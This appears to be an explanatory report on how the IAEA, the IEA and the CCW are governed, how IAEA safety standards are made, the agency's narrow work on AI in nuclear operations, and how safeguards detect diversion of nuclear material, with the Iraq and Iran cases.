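# The IAEA, the IEA and the CCW in the Governance of Technology Risks

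## What are the IAEA, the IEA and the CCW, and do they belong to the UN?

Governments use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to deal jointly with dangerous or strategically important technologies. The IAEA, in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IEA, in Paris, was set up to protect countries against oil shortages and now publishes much of the data and forecasting that energy ministries rely on. The CCW, whose parties meet in Geneva, is a treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. All three come up in debates about governing artificial intelligence, either as models for a new institution or as existing forums where that work could be done.

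None of the three is a UN technical agency, though people sometimes group them that way. The IAEA is an independent organisation with an agreement linking it to the UN. The IEA is outside the UN. The CCW is a treaty, and UN officials run its meetings. These differences determine who can give each one a new task, who pays for that task and who can block it.

### What a specialised agency is

The UN Charter uses the term "specialised agency" only for organisations linked to the UN by a particular kind of agreement. Article 57 covers organisations that governments have set up by treaty and that have wide responsibilities in economic, social, cultural, educational, health and related fields. Article 63 lets the Economic and Social Council, the UN organ that coordinates work in those fields, make an agreement with such an organisation, subject to the General Assembly's approval. Fifteen organisations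 have this status, including the World Health Organization, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union.

Even a specialised agency has its own member states, budget and governing body, rather than being a department of the UN. The Economic and Social Council can consult it and make recommendations to it, but cannot give it orders. The IAEA is therefore more like a specialised agency than their difference in status suggests, while the IEA is very different from both.

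### The IAEA: autonomous, with a line to the Security Council

States approved the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute of the IAEA, on 23 October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, a collection of nuclear treaty texts. The Statute treats the UN's specialised agencies as separate from the IAEA. It opened founding membership to members of the UN "or of any of the specialized agencies", and it requires the IAEA to consult the agencies concerned when it writes safety standards. Article XVI authorises a relationship agreement with the UN. The UN concluded that agreement in 1957 through the General Assembly, outside the UN Charter's Article 63 procedure for specialised agencies, and UN charts list the IAEA among "related organizations".

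Because nuclear energy bears on war and peace, the IAEA reports to the General Assembly every year and to the Security Council when a question of international security arises. But the UN has little control over it. The IAEA must consider UN resolutions that concern it and, if asked, report what it did about them, but it need not obey them. Its member states decide its mandate, meaning the tasks and powers that the Statute and later decisions give it. Amending the Statute requires a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all member states.

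All IAEA members meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. The 35-member Board of Governors holds day-to-day authority. The Conference elects 22 of its members, and the outgoing Board designates the other 13, starting with the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, so the leading nuclear powers sit on the Board more or less permanently. No state has a veto. Both bodies decide most questions by a simple majority of those voting, and the size of the budget by a two-thirds majority. The Board appoints a Director General for four years, with the Conference's approval, and the staff may not take instructions from any government.

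A vote on Iran in September 2026 shows how the majority rule and the Security Council channel work in practice. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, a Reuters dispatch, the Board reported Iran to the Council for breaching its non-proliferation obligations, the first such report in 20 years. Twenty-three states voted in favour, eight abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. Under a consensus rule, any one of those three could have blocked the report. The Board had found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but took another fifteen months to report it, although under the Statute the Board "shall report" non-compliance. Reuters judged concrete action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China hold vetoes there. On its own, the Board can only cut off IAEA assistance, ask for supplied material back, and recommend that the General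 Conference suspend a member's privileges.

IAEA members can adopt resolutions by majority, but they do not always do so. Iran's mission complained that the September resolution had passed "nonconsensually", which is not a legal objection but reflects a habit of seeking agreement. That habit caused problems later that month. RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026) quotes Russia's mission in Vienna as regretting that the General Conference had agreed none of the five traditional resolutions that set the secretariat's priorities on safeguards, nuclear safety and other matters. The Conference did adopt an Egyptian text calling for safeguards on all nuclear facilities in the Middle East, according to an Egyptian foreign ministry announcement reported in Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle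 East* (2026).

The IAEA is large by the standards of this group. A CNN fact sheet (2026) lists 181 member states and about 2,500 staff. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget, which members must pay, at €442.1 million for 2026. The total for the year is €759 million, but about €188 million of that is for unfunded activities, for which the agency has to seek voluntary contributions. Members also froze the regular budget in cash terms, refusing the secretariat's request for an increase to keep pace with prices. The EU (2026) told the agency's budget committee that successive freezes were cuts in real terms that the agency could not sustain without harm to its programmes, but it still supported the budget.

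### The IEA: a body of the OECD

The IEA was a response to the oil crisis of 1973–74, when Arab producers cut output and embargoed several Western countries. In November 1974 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies, set up the IEA as an autonomous body within the OECD framework. The participating governments also signed a treaty, the Agreement on an International Energy Program, which sets out their duties to one another, such as holding emergency oil stocks. Neither the OECD's decision nor the treaty gives the UN a role. The OECD is not part of the UN, and the IEA answers to its own Governing Board, on which each member government sits.

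Because of this origin, a country must belong to the OECD to become a full member, which for decades kept out most of the countries where energy demand was growing. Since 2015 the IEA has also offered a looser status called association. Association countries join in discussions and activities but have no decision-making rights, according to Drishti IAS, an Indian exam-training site. China, India and Brazil entered this way. Africa.com's *Nigeria Deepens Global Energy Ties With IEA Deal* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Nigeria became the fourteenth association country and the first from OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation whose Arab members had set off the crisis that led to the IEA's creation.

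Full membership is also growing, though slowly. The IEA announced that ministers at their 2026 meeting unanimously invited Colombia to become the 33rd member, agreed that Brazil could begin the process of joining, and welcomed progress in talks with India, which has asked for full membership. India's request conflicts with the founding rule because India does not belong to the OECD. Romania applied in March 2026, and the Governing Board unanimously agreed to open its accession.

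The Governing Board customarily makes decisions of this kind unanimously, and the treaty requires unanimity for any decision that would place new obligations on members. The treaty allows majority decisions on much of the running of the existing programme, with votes weighted partly by oil consumption, but the Board seldom needs to count votes.

### The CCW: a treaty with a borrowed secretariat

States adopted the CCW in Geneva on 10 October 1980, at a conference that the UN had convened, and it entered into force in December 1983. The main text is a framework, and the restrictions are in protocols that each deal with one kind of weapon. A state is bound only by the protocols it has accepted. More than 125 states have joined the CCW, and they are called High Contracting Parties.

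The CCW is a treaty with no organisation of its own. It has no director, board or headquarters, and nobody could sign a relationship agreement on its behalf. Its parties hold meetings, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lends staff to run them. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) records that the secretariat at the parties' annual meeting in November 2025 consisted of three officials from that office's Geneva branch. A small Implementation Support Unit handles the work between meetings. The parties pay, based on cost estimates that they adopt for each event, and the 2026 meetings went ahead "subject to available resources" after states were reminded to honour their financial obligations. The agenda that the parties recommended for their 2026 review conference included an item on their relations with the United Nations, which suggests that the treaty is not simply a UN body.

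The parties decide by consensus, even on procedural matters, so a proposal passes only if no participating state formally objects. In September 2025, all three regional groups reported that they could not find a candidate to chair the November meeting. The Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mostly developing countries, then put forward Uganda's ambassador on the understanding that the meeting would be cut from three days to one and hold no general debate. Eighty-five parties took part in the meeting.

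A year later, at the committee preparing the review conference, Russia set a condition for accepting the rules of procedure. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), a machine-made transcript, the Russian delegate warns that the decision will be void unless non-governmental groups keep to their specialities and accuse no state. The chair took note, and the rules passed.

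### The three bodies compared

| | IAEA | IEA | CCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Autonomous organisation linked to the UN by agreement | Autonomous body within the OECD | Treaty with separate protocols |
| Founding text | Statute, in force 1957 | OECD decision and Agreement on an International Energy Program, 1974 | Convention of 1980, in force 1983 |
| Membership | 181 states | 32 states, with Colombia invited as the 33rd; 14 association countries | More than 125 parties |
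| Governing body | General Conference; 35-state Board of Governors | Governing Board of member governments | Meetings of the parties; periodic review conferences |
| Decision rule | Majority of those voting; two-thirds on the budget | Unanimity for new obligations, weighted majority for much else; consensus in practice | Consensus |
| Money | Regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026 | Members' contributions through the OECD budget, plus voluntary funding | Parties share the cost of each meeting |
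| Staff | About 2,500 | Several hundred | A handful of UN disarmament officials |
| Main outputs | Inspections, safety standards, research, technical aid | Energy statistics, forecasts, policy reviews | Protocols on particular weapons |
| Can it bind states? | Yes, through agreements they sign with it | Yes, mainly on oil emergencies | Yes, through protocols they accept |
| Can it inspect? | Yes, within those agreements | No; members review one another's policies | No |

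### Binding rules, standards and advice

The row on binding states needs careful reading because most of what these bodies produce is not legally binding. A binding rule creates a legal duty for states that have consented to it, and a state that breaks the rule breaks the law even if nobody can punish it. The CCW's protocols are binding rules, and so is the IEA's requirement to hold oil stocks. A standard is a written benchmark for doing something properly, such as siting a reactor or storing its waste, and has no legal force of its own. Advice is analysis or recommendations that a government may accept or ignore. An IEA forecast of electricity demand is advice, even if many ministries use it for planning.

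The IAEA's safety standards are the clearest example of a text that can be binding in one situation and voluntary in another. Under the agency's Statute, they apply to its own operations and to projects that use its help, and it can require states to observe them in those projects. A country that builds a reactor without such help does not have to follow the standards unless it asks the agency to apply them or writes them into national law. Many countries write them into law, which binds the companies that run the reactors even though the standards never bound the state.

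The IAEA's powers, including its power to inspect, depend on states' consent. The Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need, but only for IAEA projects and arrangements in which the parties have asked the agency to apply safeguards, its measures for checking that nuclear material stays out of weapons. A state that has signed no such agreement has no obligation to the inspectors.

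### Three functions

An international body can produce knowledge, set rules or check compliance. Producing knowledge means collecting data, running research and publishing findings. Rules can be binding or take the form of standards. Checking compliance means comparing what states do with what they have promised.

The IAEA does all three, and its budget roughly shows how its work is divided. Nuclear verification is the largest programme, at €171.4 million, or 39%, of the €436.1 million operating budget for 2026. That is nearly twice the share of the next largest, administration. Nearly all of the IEA's work is producing knowledge, but it also has a core of binding rules on oil emergencies. The CCW does little besides set rules. It has no research staff, so it relies on the knowledge of experts sent by governments and of outside bodies that attend its meetings, such as the International Committee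 of the Red Cross.

The IAEA checks compliance in two steps. Inspectors gather evidence and report any breach to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board, which is made up of governments, then decides by vote whether a breach has occurred. A body with excellent inspectors could still fail at this second step. The CCW has no inspectors and no equivalent board, so a party that suspects another of breaking a protocol has to gather its own evidence and raise the matter itself.

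## How does the IAEA produce research, standards and proposals for reform?

The IAEA has its own scientists and laboratories, but much of what it publishes draws on experts from research institutes, national regulators and power companies. Agency staff choose topics, bring the experts together, pay some of the costs and edit the results. An idea may begin in a joint research project, come up again at a meeting of specialists and appear in a technical report. If national regulators think the subject is mature enough, staff may then start work on a safety standard.

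### Research projects and technical meetings

The agency organises research mostly through coordinated research projects. According to the IAEA, 10 to 15 institutes from developing and developed countries work on a shared topic in each project for three to five years. The agency announces the topic and institutes send in proposals. In a note to its members, the IAEA (2026) asked governments to pass the latest calls for proposals on to institutions that might be interested. One project, which began in May 2024, is developing new kits for preparing technetium-99m, a radioactive substance that hospitals use in many scans.

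According to the IAEA's *How to participate*, the agency generally funds institutes in developing countries through research contracts and signs unfunded research agreements with institutes in developed countries. It pays contract money in instalments, and an agency officer must approve each yearly progress report before the next payment.

The IAEA spends little on this work. In 2018 it spent €7.1 million, with 121 projects and 1,600 contracts and agreements active. That is about €59,000 per project, or €4,400 per contract or agreement. The agency pays mainly for coordination, and the institutes and their own funders must cover most of the cost of the research.

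Staff often gather the findings in a technical document, or TECDOC, a report that gives information and practical examples but sets no standard. A TECDOC can appear fairly quickly. Slides from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describe one on how regulators should oversee parts that builders of small reactors must order long in advance. The drafters planned their first meeting for early 2026 and expected to publish in early 2027.

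Technical meetings cost even less. The IAEA's *Technical Meeting on Artificial Intelligence Use in Nuclear Operations*, an information sheet for an event in late 2026, shows how they work. Governments or invited organisations nominate the participants, who give short talks and compare experience over several days. The agency charges no fee, but participants generally pay for their own travel. It offers a few grants, normally to one person per country. Staff also use these meetings to work on draft standards.

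### Making a safety standard

The agency has more than 130 safety standards, in three tiers. The Safety Fundamentals contain the basic principles, and the Safety Requirements contain the conditions for meeting them. The Safety Guides recommend ways to satisfy the Requirements, but a country can use other methods. The Organization of Agreement States (2025), a body of US state radiation regulators, summarizes the difference as "must" in the Fundamentals, "shall" in the Requirements and "should" in the Guides.

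The IAEA's staff manual *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020) divides the making of a standard into 14 steps. A staff member called the technical officer first writes an outline, the document preparation profile, which explains why the agency needs a new or revised text and what it will cover. After an internal check, the outline goes to one or more review committees of national experts. Five committees deal with safety (nuclear installations, radiation, transport, waste and emergencies) and a sixth with nuclear security. The Commission on Safety Standards, made up of senior officials from national regulators, must then approve the outline before anyone drafts the standard.

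The technical officer drafts the text with outside experts, some of them proposed by committee members. When the committees are satisfied with the draft, the agency sends it to all member states, which normally have 120 days to comment. Each government should consult interested parties at home and send back one combined reply. The technical officer enters every comment in a table and records how it was handled. If an observer organisation and a member state make conflicting comments, the state's comment takes precedence.

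The committees then check how the staff handled the comments, and should not raise new points. An in-house specialist edits the text and may also remove "statements likely to have adverse political, financial or other consequences for the IAEA". The Commission endorses the result. Fundamentals and Requirements also need the Board of Governors' approval before publication, but Guides do not.

| Stage | Who does the work | Minimum time |
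|---|---|---|
| Outline and internal check | IAEA staff | 1.5 months |
| Approval of the outline | Review committees, then the Commission | 5.5 months |
| Drafting | Technical officer and outside experts | 2 to 12 months |
| First review of the draft | IAEA staff and review committees | 4 months |
| Comments and revision | Member states, then the technical officer | 6 to 8 months |
| Second review | IAEA staff and review committees | 4 months |
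| Editing and endorsement | Editors and the Commission | 4 months |
| Approval of Fundamentals and Requirements | Board of Governors | 3.5 months |
| Publication | IAEA staff | 1 month |

These minimum times add up to 28 to 40 months for a Guide, plus three and a half months for a text that needs the Board's approval. The lower figure assumes two months of drafting, which the manual allows only for an addendum to an existing standard.

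The revision of a 2010 guide on licensing nuclear installations took almost four years to get from an outline to the Commission's 59th meeting. The outline, in the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022), is dated May 2022. Member states had until 25 May 2025 to comment on the draft, according to *Drafts Safety Standards posted for official comment by Member States*, a notice from WNTI, a nuclear transport industry body. CSN (2026), the Spanish regulator, lists the guide among the texts up for approval at the meeting. A new guide on how regulators should learn from experience, outlined in 2023, reached the same meeting in well under three years.

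The Commission has begun trying to speed up its work on the standards. In May 2025 all 26 countries on it approved a long-term plan for the standards, according to the Swiss regulator ENSI's announcement *Long-term strategy for IAEA safety standards adopted*. That December the Commission backed cutting the review of drafts from two rounds to one and the time states have to comment from 120 days to 60, according to the Russian regulator Rostekhnadzor's report *Rostechnadzor delegation takes part in 58th meeting of IAEA Safety Standards Commission* (2025). It also agreed to review the standards every five years.

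Sixty days may be too short for a small regulator that has to consult hospitals, companies and several ministries. In the long-term plan, the IAEA (2025) also says that stability matters because countries may copy parts of the standards into their own regulations. Each revision can leave those national rules out of date, which is a reason not to revise the standards too often.

### How a standard becomes law

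Even a standard that the Board has approved binds only the agency's own operations and the projects it helps, because the agency does not license or supervise anyone else's reactors. The Fundamentals treat safety regulation as a national responsibility, and the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2023) for the guide on regulatory experience cites this principle.

A standard usually becomes law because a national regulator chooses to use it. According to CSN, most states use the standards as a benchmark when they write or change their nuclear rules. Countries with long experience and large regulators may do so too. In the United States, for example, the NRC has prepared a final rule to bring requirements for transporting radioactive material into line with the IAEA's.

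Transport standards also reach states through other international bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization incorporate the IAEA's transport regulations into their rules on dangerous goods, which bind states under aviation and shipping treaties. The agency encourages this by inviting other organisations to co-sponsor standards, and it expects a co-sponsor of a Safety Requirement to base its own requirements on the text.

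### Peer-review missions

The IAEA can check how well a country applies the standards, but only if the country invites it. One service reviews national regulators, and another reviews how power plants are operated. The review teams include experts from other countries, who compare what they find with the agency's standards and recommend improvements.

At Belgium's request, an IAEA team spent five days there in March 2026 to check what the country had done about the findings of a 2023 mission, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Mission Recognizes Belgium's Continued Commitment to Strengthen Nuclear and Radiation Safety*, a copy of an IAEA release. A return visit puts some pressure on a government to act, but the agency cannot penalize one that does nothing. A government that expects a bad report can also choose not to invite a team.

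The IAEA analysed its mission reports and found recommendations about regulators' independence, staffing, skills, and systems of rules and licences. These problems are often political because regulators depend on their governments for money and legal powers. The Commission wants staff to collect such findings systematically and use them when revising the standards.

Standards and safety missions come under a programme that also covers nuclear security. The IAEA gave that programme €42.8 million of its operating budget for 2026, a quarter of what it gave to verification.

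### Where reform proposals come from

Proposals to reform the IAEA come from its staff (the Secretariat), the Director General, outside commissions and member states. Member states decide which proposals take effect, often by choosing what to fund. When they froze the regular budget for 2026–2027, for example, they cut the Secretariat's proposal by 3.8% a year, or €51 million over the two years.

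An earlier and much larger request for money had come from outside the staff, from a commission of eminent persons appointed by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei and chaired by former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo. In 2008 the commission looked at the agency's role up to 2020 and beyond. It suggested that the budget might have to double by 2020 and called for states to accept binding safety standards and international peer reviews. Governments did not accept these obligations, and the regular budget has risen from a little under €300 million then to €442.1 million now, which is well short of double even before allowing for inflation.

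The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 gave reformers a better opportunity. An earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that ran the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. At a ministerial conference in Vienna that June, Director General Yukiya Amano proposed that the agency review the safety of one reactor in ten over three years, choosing them at random. He argued that operators would take more care if any plant might be chosen. The ministers asked him to draw up an action plan.

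The Board approved the plan in September 2011 and the General Conference endorsed it later that month. The plan's twelve groups of actions covered matters such as reassessing plants against extreme natural hazards, emergency preparedness and the safety standards. Instead of introducing random reviews, the plan encouraged each country with nuclear power plants to volunteer to host at least one review of plant operations within three years. Some governments, including Germany and Switzerland, had wanted stricter measures. Others, including the United States, China and India, insisted that safety should remain under national control.

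The technical part of the plan went further than the part on inspections. Staff and regulators checked the Safety Requirements against the lessons of the accident, and in March 2015 the Board approved revisions to five of them. The revised texts, published in 2016, put more weight on larger safety margins against natural hazards, on backup power and cooling, and on accidents that affect several reactors at one site.

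Switzerland meanwhile proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a binding 1994 treaty for which the IAEA provides the secretariat. The amendment would have required new plants to meet the aim of preventing large radioactive releases and used the same aim to guide upgrades to old plants. The parties could not agree on it at a conference in February 2015 and instead adopted the Vienna Declaration, which contains similar principles but is not legally binding. Fukushima led to changes in the standards within about five years, but states kept the right to decide whether to follow them and whether to let reviewers in.

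Member states make their own proposals through General Conference resolutions. These guide the agency's policy for the following year, as Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions* explains. Delegates negotiate the wording at length. RIA Novosti quotes Russia's mission as saying that the 2025 session ran until nearly Saturday morning and that the 2026 session, where delegates agreed none of the five usual texts, was about 20 hours shorter. The programme and budget still authorise the agency's work, but without those texts staff have less recent guidance on what members want.

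### What the agency does on AI

The IAEA's work on AI covers the use of AI in the nuclear field and the use of nuclear power for data centres, not the safety of AI in general. The agency sets no rules for companies that build general-purpose AI models and does not test those models for dangerous abilities.

Member states have described the task in similarly narrow terms. In a 2024 IAEA General Conference resolution, *Strengthening the Agency's activities related to nuclear science, technology and applications*, they noted possible uses of AI across nuclear science and stressed international cooperation. They also took note of an IAEA training publication on AI for medical physicists, who make sure that hospitals use radiation correctly. A 2022 IAEA book surveyed AI in areas such as medicine, farming, fusion research and nuclear power.

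In December 2025 the agency held its first symposium on AI and nuclear energy, over two days in Vienna. Its two themes were powering data centres with nuclear energy, and the opportunities and challenges of AI in the nuclear sector. Representatives of more than 250 organisations came, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *IAEA hosts landmark symposium* (2025), which described the result as an "Atoms for Algorithms" alliance between the two industries. Google and Oracle were among the technology companies that attended, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Hosts First International Symposium on AI and Nuclear Energy*. The agency planned to use the outcomes in a framework for responsible use of AI, but only "in the nuclear domain", according to a flyer for the IAEA's *International Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Energy*.

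Since then the agency has continued its work on AI through its usual research projects, expert groups and guidance. *New research project on computer security for nuclear AI*, Kisii University's copy of an agency call, describes a project to find weaknesses in AI systems that nuclear facilities use and ways to protect them. Proposals were due just before the symposium. The calls that the IAEA (2026) opened in the first half of 2026 include one for a project on AI-assisted testing of structures after disasters.

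An IAEA working group on AI connects more than 130 experts from 30 member states and several international organisations. Its seven task forces cover subjects such as cybersecurity, training and how people work with AI systems. One develops methods for judging whether an AI tool is trustworthy enough for a safety-critical task. The group advised the agency to share its results more widely and ask states what they needed, and the IAEA scheduled a technical meeting on AI in nuclear operations for 30 November to 4 December 2026. Planned topics ranged from predictive maintenance to the safety classification of AI applications. Only states with nuclear plants or advanced plans for them, and states in the working group, could send participants.

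The IAEA is unlikely to publish a safety standard devoted to AI soon. Under the long-term plan, it should wait until a new subject is mature before starting a Safety Guide and use other publications in the meantime. ENSI gives AI as an example of a fast-moving subject that belongs in those other publications. The IAEA can revise existing guidance sooner. According to WNTI's *Chair's report IAEA NSGC 27*, the nuclear security committee has approved a revision of the guidance on computer security for control systems at nuclear facilities, partly to take account of AI.

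## How does the IAEA check that nuclear material is not used for weapons?

By joining the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised never to acquire them. Article III obliges each of these countries to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all its nuclear material under IAEA accounting, monitoring and inspection. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, which the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, have voluntary agreements that cover only the civilian sites they choose to offer. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular facilities.

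Safeguards are meant to reveal the diversion of nuclear material early enough for other governments to react, and to deter it by making discovery likely. They cannot physically stop a government from taking its own plutonium. The standard agreement, which governments negotiated in 1970 and 1971, calls for the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material. The agency has since defined both terms numerically.

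A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make one bomb. For uranium, the amount depends on enrichment, which is the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3–5%, uranium at 20% or more counts as highly enriched, and weapons designers want about 90%.

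| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Within one month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Within one month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Within three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Within one year |

The time limits reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Plutonium metal might take about a week, while spent fuel would first need months of chemical processing. The threshold quantities allow for material lost in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and some weapons analysts argue that a skilled designer would need much less, which would make the agency's thresholds too high.

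### Balancing the books

Under a safeguards agreement, a state first declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where. It also gives the agency the design of each facility so that inspectors can work out how material might leave it. Operators divide their plants into "material balance areas", measure the material that enters or leaves each one, and report the changes through a national authority. About once a year, they also take an inventory of the material in each area.

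The books hardly ever balance exactly. Some material sticks to pipes, some goes out with the waste, and every instrument has an error. Safeguards staff call the difference "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel. If a plant of that size starts the year with 500 kg, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and ends with 530 kg, then 20 kg is unaccounted for, enough for two bombs. But if the measurement uncertainty is 1% of the throughput, the balance has a standard error of 80 kg. Measurement error alone would then produce an apparent surplus or shortfall of at least 20 kg in about four years out of five.

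Only a very large diversion would stand out from this noise. Suppose inspectors accept a false alarm in one out of every 20 years in which nothing is diverted. If the errors follow a normal distribution, inspectors should raise the alarm when the gap exceeds 1.65 standard errors, or 132 kg. A state that took 132 kg would still have an even chance of escaping detection, because measurement errors would push the apparent gap below the alarm level half the time. For a 95% chance of detection, the true loss has to be another 1.65 standard errors higher, or about 264 kg in total, which is 33 significant quantities. A state that took only 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%.

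Better measurement would narrow the gap but not close it. To detect the loss of 8 kg in a year with the same reliability, the plant would have to cut its standard error to 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of its throughput. The plant could also draw up the balance every month. A month's throughput is 667 kg, with a standard error of 6.7 kg, so inspectors could detect a sudden loss of 22 kg. That is still nearly three bombs' worth, and a state could take a smaller amount each month instead. If the error comes from a badly calibrated instrument, it is also in the same direction every month, so inspectors learn little more from twelve balances than from one.

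At Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant, the cumulative gap in the plutonium accounts had reached 206 kg by 2003, after about 25 years of operation. Officials later recalculated it as 59 kg. Nobody produced evidence of a diversion, but inspectors could not have ruled one out from the accounts alone.

### Seals, cameras, inspections and swipes

Because accounting is imprecise at large plants, the IAEA also watches the material. After measuring a container, an inspector can close it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving a trace. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the inspector does not have to measure the contents again. Cameras in tamper-resistant boxes photograph storage ponds and transfer routes at set intervals, and radiation detectors run unattended in areas that people cannot enter. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge". If a state interrupts it, for example by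 removing a camera, inspectors have to measure everything again and may never learn what happened during the gap.

Inspectors also check whether the operator's records are true. They compare the building with its declared design, read the accounts and measure a random sample of items. Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. A state that wanted 8 kg could empty four cans. A standard formula gives the number of cans to measure as n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), where N is the number of cans, d the number emptied and β the acceptable chance of missing them all. For a 90% chance of finding at least one empty can, β is 0.1, and inspectors must measure 88 cans. A more careful state would take a little from every can, so inspectors also measure a few cans very precisely or send samples to the agency's laboratories near Vienna.

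Environmental sampling can reveal nuclear work that does not appear in a state's accounts. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. Their isotopes show whether someone has enriched uranium there and roughly how far. In its resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), adopted on 12 June, the IAEA's Board complained that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for uranium particles at places it had never declared. But a particle can arrive on second-hand equipment, and it does not show how much material was once in the room.

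Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. If the agency carries out as many field verifications in 2026, its verification budget of €171.4 million will come to about €57,000 for each one, including the cost of laboratories, equipment and headquarters staff.

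### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, usually twice a year, and accounted for all the reactor fuel Iraq had declared. Meanwhile Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in undeclared buildings, some of them at Tuwaitha. One of its methods used large electromagnets, a technique the United States had abandoned after the Second World War.

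The programme came to light only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991. The UN Security Council made inspections a condition of the ceasefire and gave inspectors access to undeclared sites. In June 1991 an inspection team photographed lorries carrying the magnet equipment away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq later admitted that after invading Kuwait in August 1990 it had also begun a crash programme to make a bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel. It hoped to finish between inspections, but the war interrupted the work.

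Inspectors had thus correctly reported that the declared fuel was in place but had missed a weapons programme nearby. They could legally request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but they had little information to base a request on and no practice of making one.

The Board closed part of this gap in 1992. It affirmed the IAEA's right to carry out special inspections and asked states to submit the design of a new facility as soon as they decided to build it, rather than as late as 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Other changes needed new consent from states, and in May 1997 the Board approved a model text for these changes, the Additional Protocol.

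| | Comprehensive agreement alone | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Also uranium mines, fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, the making and export of key equipment, and ten-year plans |
| Where inspectors can go | Mainly agreed points in declared facilities; elsewhere by special inspection | Also any building on a nuclear site and other places connected with the declaration; other locations to take samples |
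| Notice for access | Usually 24 hours to a week | Usually 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already at the site |
| What the agency can conclude | Declared material remains in peaceful use | After a full evaluation, all nuclear material remains in peaceful use |

The protocol is useful mainly because it gives analysts more information to compare. For example, the agency can ask for an explanation and request a visit if a state declares that it makes parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, but has no enrichment plant. It can do the same if another country reports exports that the state has left out of its declaration.

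The Additional Protocol does not let inspectors go wherever and whenever they want. A state can restrict what they see to protect commercial or military secrets, as long as they can still answer the question they came to investigate. The protocol is also voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but a state can meet all its obligations under the NPT without doing so.

### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

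When inspectors find a discrepancy, the agency's staff first ask the state to explain it. A corrected report or another measurement usually resolves the discrepancy. If the state does not cooperate, the Director General tells the Board, which can declare that certain steps are "essential and urgent" and call on the state to take them without delay. Between June 2020 and November 2024 the Board adopted five such resolutions on Iran.

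The Board can then make two more serious findings. It can find the state in non-compliance, which under Article XII.C of the Statute it must report to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also find that the agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material. The second finding requires no proof of a diversion, so a state cannot escape criticism by keeping inspectors out. The Board made both findings against Iran on 12 June 2025, according to Director General Rafael Grossi's report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

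The Security Council can order a state to act and can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto the decision. In 2006, the Council told Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate with the IAEA, and it imposed sanctions when Iran did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council suspended those resolutions under a 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its programme.

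### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Inspectors had already lost the ability to monitor much of Iran's nuclear programme before the bombing began. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified, and the rule on providing early design information. In June 2022 it removed the monitoring equipment the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost track of Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and would not be able to restore that knowledge. But inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there.

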